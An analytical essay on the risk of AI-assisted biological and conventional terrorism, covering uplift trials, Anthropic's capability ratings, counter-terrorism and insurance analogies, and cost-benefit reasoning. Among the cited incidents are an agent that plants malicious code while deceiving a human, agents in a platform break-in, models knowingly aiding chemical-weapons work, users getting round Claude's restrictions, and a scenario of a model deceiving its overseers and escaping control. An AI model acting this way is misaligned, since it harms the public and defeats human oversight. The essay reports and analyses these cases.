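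There have been exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Amodei puts the toll at 14 dead and hundreds injured, while *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) gives 13 dead and thousands injured. The paper also names Asahara Shoko as the cult's leader, whereas Amodei gives that title to Seiichi Endo, a member trained in virology. The cult also tried and failed to produce anthrax and Ebola. None of these attackers used a contagious disease, and Amodei thinks this is because even they couldn't make or obtain one.

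Three famous cases cannot show that motive and ability tend to exclude each other. Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which is some evidence against the idea. Amodei replies in a footnote that if attacks are difficult, the people who succeed will be capable, whatever the pattern among people who would like to attack. He is right, but this also means that the record of successful attacks cannot confirm his view. School shootings are better evidence for it, because they take little skill and people with little skill commit them.

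### A rare motive among many people

Amodei argues that even if the motive is extremely rare, it "only has to materialize once". This is a claim about large numbers, and it can be written down. Suppose that N people are able to carry out an attack and that each has a chance p of trying in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that one particular person does not try is 1 − p, and the chance that none of them tries is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one attempt is therefore

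1 − (1 − p)^N

With a million people able to act, the results are as follows.

| Yearly chance that one person tries (p) | At least one attempt in a year | At least one attempt in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 10% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | 1% |

The risk ranges from near-certainty within a decade to a remote possibility across these values of p, though all of them sound negligible. Nobody has measured p, and it is hard to see how anybody could, because no group of a million people has ever had this ability. Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people will decide to exterminate humanity. That is roughly one in a billion, which would put even a world with a million capable people in the bottom row. Presumably more people want to kill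 thousands or millions than want to kill everyone, but we can only guess how many more.

N is also uncertain, though there is at least one count of people who had AI without the usual protection. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models between May 2025 and April 2026 without the filters that block help with biological weapons. If the models had made every contractor capable of an attack, a p of one in a million would give about a 5% chance of an attempt in a year, and one in a hundred million would give 0.05%. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, may matter more in the long run. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the researcher Steph Guerra reports that several are about as capable as frontier models and that her team could remove their safeguards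 easily and cheaply.

The formula also assumes that people decide independently, but Amodei gives a reason to doubt this. He notes that murderers copy one another, which is why serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became more common later. Copying would bunch attempts together, so for the same yearly average, more years would pass with no attempts but some could have several.

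The 63% in the top row is the yearly chance of an attempt, and attempts can fail. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the yearly chance of a successful attack would be 1%. AI would mainly affect how many people could make a serious attempt and how often they succeeded. Guerra says it is difficult to assess whether AI also makes people more likely to try.

### Would violent people choose a plague?

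Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument, though he rarely hears it, is that few unskilled people might want to carry out a biological attack even if AI made it possible for them. The attacker could easily infect himself. A disease is hard to aim at particular victims, and spreading one does not resemble the military fantasies that attract many violent men. The work would still take months, and most disturbed people lack the patience for that.

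He calls this "very flimsy protection". Disturbed people's motives can change without warning, and some attackers have already used AI, though not for biology. Ideological terrorists can also be very patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. Anyone who wants to kill as many people as possible has an obvious reason to consider biology. Future weapons might also be able to target people of a particular ancestry, which would add another motive.

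This reply is weaker than it looks, because it moves between two groups of people. Disturbed loners are numerous but impatient, while patient terrorists are far fewer and usually work in groups that need a shared ideology and can attract police attention. To get both a large N and a p that is not tiny, Amodei's argument needs many people who are both murderous and patient. He may still be right that an attack will come eventually. He says he would bet against one happening as soon as it becomes possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major attack over a few years and millions of people.

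Real cases are few and ambiguous. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the Guardian, describes an alleged plot in India in which a doctor and others used chatbots and AI search tools to look for information about the poison ricin. It isn't clear that the answers helped them. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins, and some had found ways round its restrictions. These were not necessarily weapons projects, since legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics. The people involved were trained scientists, and Filippa Lentzos of King's College London says that in such cases AI amplifies existing expertise. That is a different danger from AI giving a lone amateur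 the abilities of an expert.

### What happened when novices tried

Researchers call the extra chance of success that a person gains from AI "uplift". The strongest public evidence on it comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not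 know who had used AI.

Four of the AI users (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the others (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. AI users did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the others, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

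The result is less reassuring than the headline figures suggest, because so few people completed the tasks. The researchers had planned for about 40% of AI users and 19% of the others to complete the central tasks. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The trial also left out finding materials and setting up a laboratory, so it provides little evidence about a whole weapons project. One of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers. Funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

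Amodei writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements showed AI perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. Doubling is within the range found in the laboratory trial, but tripling looks unlikely, at least for laboratory work. Anthropic also measured something different from that trial. In the Anthropic trial described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. None of the other six developers the institute examined had reported a human trial of this kind by July 2025.

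AI seems to help far more when people can do everything on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On three of the four question sets that experts also answered, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of the models.

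One explanation for the gap between the two studies is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by doing laboratory work. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the trial's chat records and notebooks and found another. In one task, the original analysis had counted 56 AI users as choosing suitable materials, of whom only 12 succeeded, which suggested that poor practical skill was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered several options and later used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded (41%), about twice the rate that the original count implied.

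Those 29 may have been more able to begin with, so better advice might not have brought the others up to 41%. The reanalysis still matters because models have improved. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Both groups write for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also helps to build Anthropic's tests. Better answers on a computer do not show that novices now succeed in a laboratory, and nobody seems to have repeated the trial with 2026 models.

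An attacker would also need things that no chatbot can supply. Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway that also involves obtaining materials and overcoming technical and practical barriers. However, Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus, and in January 2026 no federal rule required American suppliers to screen orders. The government has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* article listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

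### What Anthropic has found in its own models

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on testing, with each major model. For biology and chemistry, Anthropic assesses two capabilities, which it calls CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 means the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 means it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

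In January Amodei thought that models without safeguards were probably nearing the point where they could guide someone with a science degree outside biology through the whole process of producing a weapon. By June Anthropic was treating Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. The model's system card, reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, places it below CB-2 but calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It adds that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic classified Claude Opus 5 the same way in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, again places the model at CB-1 and below CB-2, with "some uncertainty".

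CB-1 is partly a precautionary label. Anthropic first introduced stronger biological safeguards in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift for people with basic scientific training. That is a weaker finding than showing that uplift occurs, so the classification of Mythos 5.1 is compatible with the results of the Boston trial, especially as the models are more than a year apart.

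Anthropic ran most of the tests on Mythos 5.1 itself. Outsiders have helped write some of its biological tests, including SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, which helped with those for an earlier model, according to the profile *SecureBio*. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment based on the published evidence, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but found that this conclusion rested largely on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. The reviewers were also concerned that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had given outsiders a version of the model to test for other dangers. This is a serious weakness because Anthropic admits some uncertainty about whether the model falls short of CB-2.

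A model's willingness to help is separate from its skill. In February Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had sometimes knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in tests where they operated a computer. The company called the risk low but not negligible, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

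### From thousands of deaths to everyone

The Tokyo attack killed 13 or 14 people. An attack could kill thousands without a contagious disease, but killing millions would almost certainly require one, because a disease can spread on its own while vaccines, tests and treatments all have to be delivered to people. Amodei warns of attacks with "casualties potentially in the millions or more", and thinks some biological agents could kill that many if a determined attacker released them.

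Causing extinction would be much harder than causing mass casualties. A disease that killed 99% of humanity would still leave 80 million people alive. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that natural barriers and people's responses would both make it harder for any disease to kill everyone. Lethal diseases also tend to spread less well. They think traditional microbiology is unlikely to overcome these barriers, though future biotechnology might. They conclude that terrorists could theoretically cause extinction or the collapse of civilisation, but that the likelihood is "extremely low" in the near to medium term.

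Fewer people would want to cause human extinction, too. Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three kinds of belief that might lead a group to attempt it: that a corrupt world must be destroyed so that a better one can begin, that nature would be better off without humans, or that ending all life would end all suffering. Even some groups with such beliefs want survivors. RISE, a radical environmental group, planned to repopulate the Earth with a small band of its own revolutionaries.

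So the calculation with a million people does not carry over to extinction. If killing everyone requires a new kind of organism, only the few people with CB-2 abilities could do it, at least until AI can replace them, and hardly any of them will want to. That makes both N and p smaller. Amodei's one example of an organism that could threaten all life is mirror life. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules in existing ones, and it is possible that nothing on Earth could break them down. He says there is substantial scientific uncertainty about mirror life and that helping someone create it would take AI far more capable than today's.

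Developers still tend to put all these outcomes in one category. In a proposal for regulation, Anthropic lists biological weapons and loss of control together as catastrophic risks. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that the heads of AI companies count AI-designed bioweapons among the ways humanity could end, although quite a few scientists think present precautions are enough. One practical reason for grouping these outcomes is that a filter that stops a model from helping with a small attack may also stop it from helping with a large one. Another is that nobody can be sure in advance how far a new disease would spread. Kallenborn and Ackerman add that a terrible attack could also contribute to extinction indirectly, by leaving governments unwilling or unable to deal with other threats to humanity's survival.

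Expected deaths provide another reason. The table uses invented probabilities and assumes one attempt a year on average.

| Outcome | Assumed chance | Yearly chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands die | 1 in 100 attempts | 1 in 100 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Millions die | 1 in 10 of those attacks | 1 in 1,000 | 5 million | 5,000 |
| Everyone dies | 1 in 1,000 of the attacks that kill millions | 1 in 1 million | 8 billion | 8,000 |

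Under these assumptions, extinction is a thousand times less likely than an attack that kills millions, yet it accounts for more expected deaths. That result depends entirely on assuming that one in a thousand of those attacks would kill everyone. If the figure were one in a million, the expected deaths from extinction would fall from 8,000 a year to eight. No trial or system card gives any reason to prefer one figure to the other.

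A company can reasonably group the outcomes when deciding which requests a model should refuse, but it is misleading to treat evidence for one outcome as evidence for another. The trials and most of the findings in the system cards concern help with known techniques and weapons, so they are evidence about attacks that might kill thousands and perhaps millions. The risk of such attacks is enough to support Amodei's case for strong safeguards, because a small yearly chance of millions of deaths would justify a great deal of spending.

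## Terrorism prevention as a model for managing AI risk

Several writers on AI policy think governments and AI companies should approach the most severe risks from AI much as counter-terrorism agencies approach attacks, which are rare, very damaging and hard to predict. These agencies cannot wait for proof that a plot is real, because the proof may come only when the attack happens. When they succeed, outsiders cannot easily tell whether they prevented an attack or none was coming.

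Prevention is hard to fund because its successes are invisible. Moira Bergin, who directs the Democratic staff of a congressional cybersecurity subcommittee, complained in December 2026 that it is "hard to do a ribbon cutting next to some security licenses", according to MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*. She was talking about secure computer networks, but a company that stops its AI model from helping someone start a plague has equally little to show for its work.

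*Big bang, low bar* (2023) uses its title as a slogan for acting early, meaning that the bigger the possible damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. Amodei reasons this way about AI and biology, including mirror life. He grants that such risks are obscure and might seem unlikely, but thinks their consequences are large enough to rank them among the most serious. The slogan doesn't specify what taking a risk seriously involves, which could be anything from a research grant to a worldwide ban.

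### Who draws the comparison

The comparison comes mainly from policy writers and former security officials. No prominent employee of a frontier AI developer seems to have made it outright. Amodei comes close in an essay that asks readers to imagine themselves as a national security adviser, but he discusses terrorists as a danger and does not present counter-terrorism as a model for managing AI. In a later essay he wrote that the best analogy for now is to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if their makers or operators are careless. He wants regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees flight safety in the United States.

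Jen Easterly makes the comparison most explicitly. She ran the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025 and had earlier been head of counter-terrorism at the White House, as she recalls in MeriTalk's *Easterly Voices Urgent Need to Set AI Regulatory Landscape*. Her article *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026) compares the AI incidents of summer 2026 with the intelligence American officials had in summer 2001. They had a memo about suspicious students at Arizona flight schools, knew that two al-Qaeda operatives had entered the country, and were receiving a stream of reports of an imminent plot, but nobody connected this information in time.

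Easterly sees similar signals in recent AI incidents. An Anthropic agent tried to plant malicious code in open-source software, using invented identities to deceive a human. OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions in the Hugging Face break-in before the platform contained them, and OpenAI did not realise for several days that the agents were its own. She wants a weekly council of technical leaders from the AI companies and senior intelligence officials to identify the most dangerous plausible explanation for such signals. One White House official would then have to decide how to respond.

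Easterly's other examples are the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident, all of which followed warnings. The list leaves out warnings that came to nothing, so it cannot show how often warnings deserve action. She accepts that many do not. A weekly meeting takes so little time that it is worthwhile even if most alarms are false, but shutting down a company's main product would require stronger evidence.

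### Keeping dangerous tools away from attackers

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang borrow from nonproliferation, the effort to stop weapons of mass destruction from spreading. Schmidt used to run Google. Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, when the paper was published and now leads Meta's work on AI models. The three think rival superpowers can deter one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Because terrorists are harder to deter, the three want states to deny them the means of attack.

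| What states already do | The AI equivalent | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Control fissile material and chemical ingredients | Compute security | Track shipments of advanced chips and add features that report their location |
| Guard weapons secrets | Information security | Stop rogue groups from stealing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training |
| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | AI security | Detect malicious requests and refuse them |

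Chips suit this approach best because they are physical objects that require enormous factories to make. Model weights are a computer file, so unlike a smuggler who sells uranium, a thief who passes them on keeps a copy, and nobody can recall the copies already shared. Companies give up this kind of control as soon as they publish their weights. Hendrycks and colleagues also admit that the politics is harder than the engineering. Getting many countries to enforce export controls is an open-ended task, unlike adding a location feature to a chip.

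Denial also does little about loss of control. A misaligned model running on its developer's own computers already has the chips and the weights.

Counter-terrorism relies on several layers of defence, such as intelligence work, passenger screening and locked cockpit doors, so that an attack can still be stopped if one layer fails. Amodei proposes a similar approach to biological attacks. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a separate filter blocks dangerous answers. Suppliers of DNA would screen their orders. The last layer would be early detection, protective equipment and rapid vaccines, though he expects less of it because diseases spread faster than governments respond.

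If three layers each stopped 90% of attempts and failed independently, one attempt in a thousand would get through. But real layers may share a weakness. For example, a convincing story about legitimate research might get past both the model's training and the filter. If every attempt that got past the first layer also got past the second, the second would add no protection, and one attempt in a hundred would get through.

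### Preparing for an emergency of unknown form

Counter-terrorism planners rehearse for attacks without knowing when, where or how they will happen. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to AI and also draws on cybersecurity and pandemic planning. It describes plausible emergencies, examines how the US government would detect and respond to them, and looks for gaps. Its three scenarios are an AI system that escapes control, foreign theft of model weights, and users who bypass a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon.

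In the first scenario, a company's new model speeds up AI research tenfold. Tests show that it is close to being able to deceive the scientists overseeing it, but the company fears a less careful rival and uses the model for its own research anyway. Some employees are alarmed and would warn the government, but do not know whom to call. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend a hotline staffed by people who understand AI, regular government interviews with company employees, and auditors who work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. They also want emergency drills and "triggers", which are findings agreed in advance that would start a response.

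Most of this is cheap, and much of it would help in an unforeseen emergency. Triggers are the weaker part because, in the scenario, the evaluators do not think they could tell whether the model was lying, so a dangerous model might pass the test that should set off the alarm.

### Insurance backed by the state

After September 2001, insurers and reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers) stopped selling terrorism cover, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. The Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses and shares the largest losses between insurers and the government.

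Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its yearly premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. The government pays 80% of the losses above that. If an insurer with $500 million in premiums faced $600 million in claims from a large attack, it would pay the first $100 million and 20% of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $200 million. The government would pay the other $400 million and might later recover some of it through a surcharge on commercial premiums. The scheme does not cover losses above $100 billion a year.

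Mike Flood, the Republican congressman who sponsored a bill to extend the federal terrorism insurance programme, said in a speech that no one has ever made a claim under it (Legal Newsline, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*, 2026). The House nevertheless passed his bill by 373 votes to 15 in June 2026, and the Senate unanimously approved its own version in September (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). Both would extend the programme by seven years, but they set different thresholds (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026). Politicians will evidently support protection that nobody has yet used, although people still remember the attack that prompted this programme.

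Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) think the most useful part of the programme for AI is the annual data call, in which the US Treasury describes a detailed hypothetical attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 version, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives insurers the crash coordinates and an assumed recovery time for the cloud service, and they estimate their losses, including disability claims. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017. The whole programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year to run.

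The three want the government to do the same for AI catastrophes. They concede that such catastrophes could be global and could trigger one another, so a program for AI might have to be far larger. But in the autumn of 2001 people thought terrorism was uninsurable too, and much of the damage from an AI-assisted plague or cyberattack would be of a kind insurers already know how to estimate.

That argument is fair for disasters that insurers would survive. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants produced losses of more than $240 billion, already well over the scheme's limit, and an extinction would leave nobody to claim or pay. For the data call, insurers also estimate only what an attack would cost, not how likely it is, and likelihood is the number that people arguing about AI most want.

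### Pricing disasters that have not happened

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes having underwriters, who price insurance, estimate likelihoods as well. It starts from the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to judge future risks only by past experience. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. One team would write detailed scenarios, which moves events out of the unimagined group. Underwriters would then estimate the probability and losses of each scenario, and the two teams would repeat the process.

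The simplest version of their model comes from insurance. Let N(t) be the number of catastrophes up to time t, and let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the loss from each. The total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

If the size of each loss does not depend on how many catastrophes occur, the expected total loss is their expected number multiplied by the average loss. One catastrophe a century costing $1 trillion comes to $10 billion a year. An analyst who counts only past catastrophes would put both the expected number and the expected loss at zero.

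*Dark Speculation* recommends keeping the writers independent of the underwriters, so that nobody prices a disaster they invented. This matters because people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one, as psychologists have found, although each added detail can only make it less likely. In its 2024 data call, the Treasury imagined a radioactive car bomb exploding at a particular corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. That exact attack will almost certainly never happen, so an underwriter has to price the full range of similar attacks it represents. For AI, nobody knows how often any of the disasters in such a range would occur. The process might still expose careless reasoning, and its designers hope it will reduce both overreaction and complacency.

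### The one percent doctrine

The best-known rule for acting on thin evidence is named after the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). Suskind reported that in November 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney heard that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met al-Qaeda's leaders. Cheney replied that if there was a 1% chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to "treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

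A 1% chance of a nuclear bomb in a terrorist's hands deserves an investigation. But using the doctrine as a rule for drastic action defeats most of the purpose of estimating probabilities. If a government faces a hundred unrelated threats, each with a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, on average one of them will be real. If removing each threat costs $20 billion, a government that treats them all as certain will spend $2 trillion to avoid an expected loss of $500 billion.

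The doctrine can also require contradictory actions. Suppose there is a 1% chance that continuing to develop AI leads to a permanent loss of control, and a 1% chance that stopping lets a hostile dictatorship build the same systems first. Someone who treats both as certain would have to both stop and continue. Drastic action also has its own risks, as the United States found after invading Iraq in 2003, largely because of weapons that turned out not to exist. Suskind also saw the doctrine at work in the decision to invade.

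The usual argument for taking a 1% risk of extinction seriously is to multiply eight billion deaths by 1%, which does not require Cheney's doctrine. The doctrine would in effect treat the 1% as a certainty, making the danger look a hundred times larger. Altman's promise that no gamble with humanity is acceptable is closer to the doctrine, because read literally it treats a one-in-a-billion risk the same as a one-in-ten risk. Amodei rejects the idea that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake, because he thinks it produces a backlash.

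### Break-even analysis

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, took a different approach to counter-terrorism in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). They asked how likely an attack would have to be for a security measure to pay for itself. Suppose a measure costs C a year and reduces the yearly chance of a loss L by a fraction r. If the chance without the measure is p, the expected saving is p × r × L a year. Setting this equal to the cost gives the break-even probability:

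p = C / (r × L)

For example, a measure that costs $10 billion a year and halves the risk of a $10 trillion loss breaks even if the yearly risk without it is 0.2% (10 billion / (0.5 × 10 trillion) = 0.002). People who think the risk is higher than that should support the measure even if they disagree about how much higher.

Mueller and Stewart applied the method to the roughly $75 billion a year that the United States had added to domestic security spending since 2001. They assumed that the money reduced the risk by 45% and that a typical attack, such as a successful car bombing in Times Square, would do $100 million of damage. The spending would break even only if terrorists would otherwise have carried out 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four a day. Attacks were nowhere near that frequent. Far bigger attacks would justify the money at much lower frequencies, so the result depends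 on which attack is assumed to be typical.

The table uses the same formula for a measure that costs $10 billion a year. Each life is valued at $1 million, far below the figure American regulators use, so human extinction counts as a loss of $8,000 trillion.

| Cut in the risk | Break-even for a $10 trillion loss | Break-even for extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% a year | 1 in 400,000 a year |
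| 1% | 10% a year | 1 in 8,000 a year |
| 0.01% | Never | 1 in 80 a year |

A tiny probability of extinction would be enough to justify a measure that halved the risk, but it is much less clear that any measure would do so. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% over three decades, spread evenly, comes to between about 0.35% and 0.75% a year. At that level, spending the $10 billion is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by 1%, but not if it reduces it by 0.01%. Two people who agree on p(doom) can therefore disagree about a policy because one of them doubts that it would work. The formula also leaves out better uses for the money, and a measure that increased the risk would have a negative r and could never break even.

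### Where the comparison breaks down

Researchers have catalogued more than 200,000 terrorist attacks since 1970, so Mueller and Stewart could compare their break-even figure with real attacks. There is no such record for extinction, and a few years of survival is weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the chance of extinction were 20% a year, humanity would have a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of surviving four years, roughly the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT. Incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in only partly make up for the missing record, because they are evidence about escapes and not about extinction.

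Societies also recover from terrorist attacks and learn from them. After 2001, airlines strengthened their cockpit doors, agencies began sharing more intelligence, and insurers eventually returned to the market. Extinction would leave no one to learn from the first failure, which is Google DeepMind's objection to "observe and mitigate", the approach of addressing harms after they appear. Terrorism prevention is a much better model for managing the risk of an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands than for managing the risk of extinction.

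Unlike counter-terrorism agencies, AI developers build the hazard they guard against. Easterly made this point in 2023, the day after the heads of the leading companies signed the statement on extinction. If they really believed it, she told them, they should "think about what you can do to slow this down" (VOA, *Key US Official Calls for Tech Companies to 'Do Something' About AI*). A developer can remove at least its own contribution to the danger by stopping work, an option counter-terrorism agencies don't have. Developers also earn money from the systems they assess, which gives them a reason to read an ambiguous warning as harmless. Amodei's comparison with aircraft is better on this point, because one company builds the plane and a separate agency decides whether it may fly.

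### Overreaction and surveillance

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warns that overreacting to the danger of AI-enabled terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state, which AI would make far more effective. He describes systems that could read and interpret all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly predicts that AI will strengthen counter-terrorism, often at substantial risk to privacy and civil liberties.

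Searching for a very rare kind of person also produces many false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 of an AI service's billion users are planning attacks, and that a monitoring system correctly classifies 99% of plotters and 99% of everyone else. It would catch 990 plotters but also flag about ten million innocent people. Fewer than one in 10,000 of the people flagged would be planning an attack, so investigators would need another way to pick out the plotters.

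The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has explained why the public may accept such measures. He argues that when people feel strongly about an outcome, they concentrate on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is, which he calls probability neglect. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which the typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was a painful electric shock, the figures were $7 and $10, so making the risk 99 times as large raised the amount by less than half.

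Human extinction is far more frightening than an electric shock, so people who picture it vividly may well give too little weight to its probability. This is a reason to distrust policies whose supporters would want exactly the same measures whether the risk were 0.1% or 10%, but it does not mean the risk is small.

Some critics would put more effort into making society harder to damage. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They prefer resilience as the general approach to catastrophic risks. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and restricted releases may concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies while drawing money and attention away from repairing vulnerable computer systems. Those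 repairs would help against attacks by criminals, foreign states or AI agents. But resilience means limiting damage and recovering from it, and recovery would be impossible after extinction.

### Conventional attacks

Terrorists mostly use guns and explosives. In September 2026 Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued that AI companies are so concerned with weapons of mass destruction that they neglect these conventional attacks. In his Breaking Defense article, *Overlooking the obvious*, he cites the companies' recent hiring, risk reports and grants, which concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Terrorists have never carried out a radiological or nuclear attack, but they kill thousands of people every year by conventional means.

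Some terrorists already use AI. The Islamic State has circulated a guide to AI tools among its supporters, and its operatives have asked AI for help with homemade bombs. Boko Haram, an extremist group in Nigeria, has used AI to plan attacks and fix weapons. Police described the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device.

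These cases show that terrorists use AI, but not how much it helps them. Brobst compares pairs of attacks to suggest how much it could help. The Boston Marathon bombers followed instructions in an al-Qaeda magazine and, by his count, killed five people. The Oklahoma City bombers had military training and weapons manuals, and killed 168. He attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI could assist. That is plausible, since incompetence ruins many attacks, but the Oklahoma City bombers also needed more than good advice to obtain and assemble thousands of pounds of material.

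Brobst wants companies to treat conventional threats as seriously as weapons of mass destruction and to judge risks by their probability as well as their size. Companies that did this could still rank biological threats first. If terrorists killed 8,000 people a year and AI made their attacks 10% deadlier, 800 more people would die each year. A plague that kills five million would cause more expected deaths than that if its yearly probability were one in 1,000 (5,000 deaths), but fewer if it were one in 10,000 (500 deaths). Nobody knows the real probability, so the ranking is uncertain, although researchers can at least count deaths from conventional terrorism.

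His remedies are also harder to apply than the existing safeguards against biological weapons. He would have models stop translating technical manuals for weapons or designing replacement parts, but soldiers, historians and engineers have ordinary reasons to ask for both. Far fewer people have an innocent reason to ask for help making a virus more dangerous. He also wants companies to work with police and intelligence agencies to identify suspicious accounts, even when users have not immediately broken the terms of use. This monitoring might stop some attacks, but it would also flag many innocent people.

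## What the companies do about the risk, and why they keep building

The thresholds for dangerous capabilities in a developer's safety framework show which dangers the company has decided to act on. Companies write these frameworks themselves and can change them. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. By July 2026 it had reached its ninth version, and five of the nine dated from 2026.

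### The dangers each framework tracks

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with a threshold | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; AI that undermines human control |
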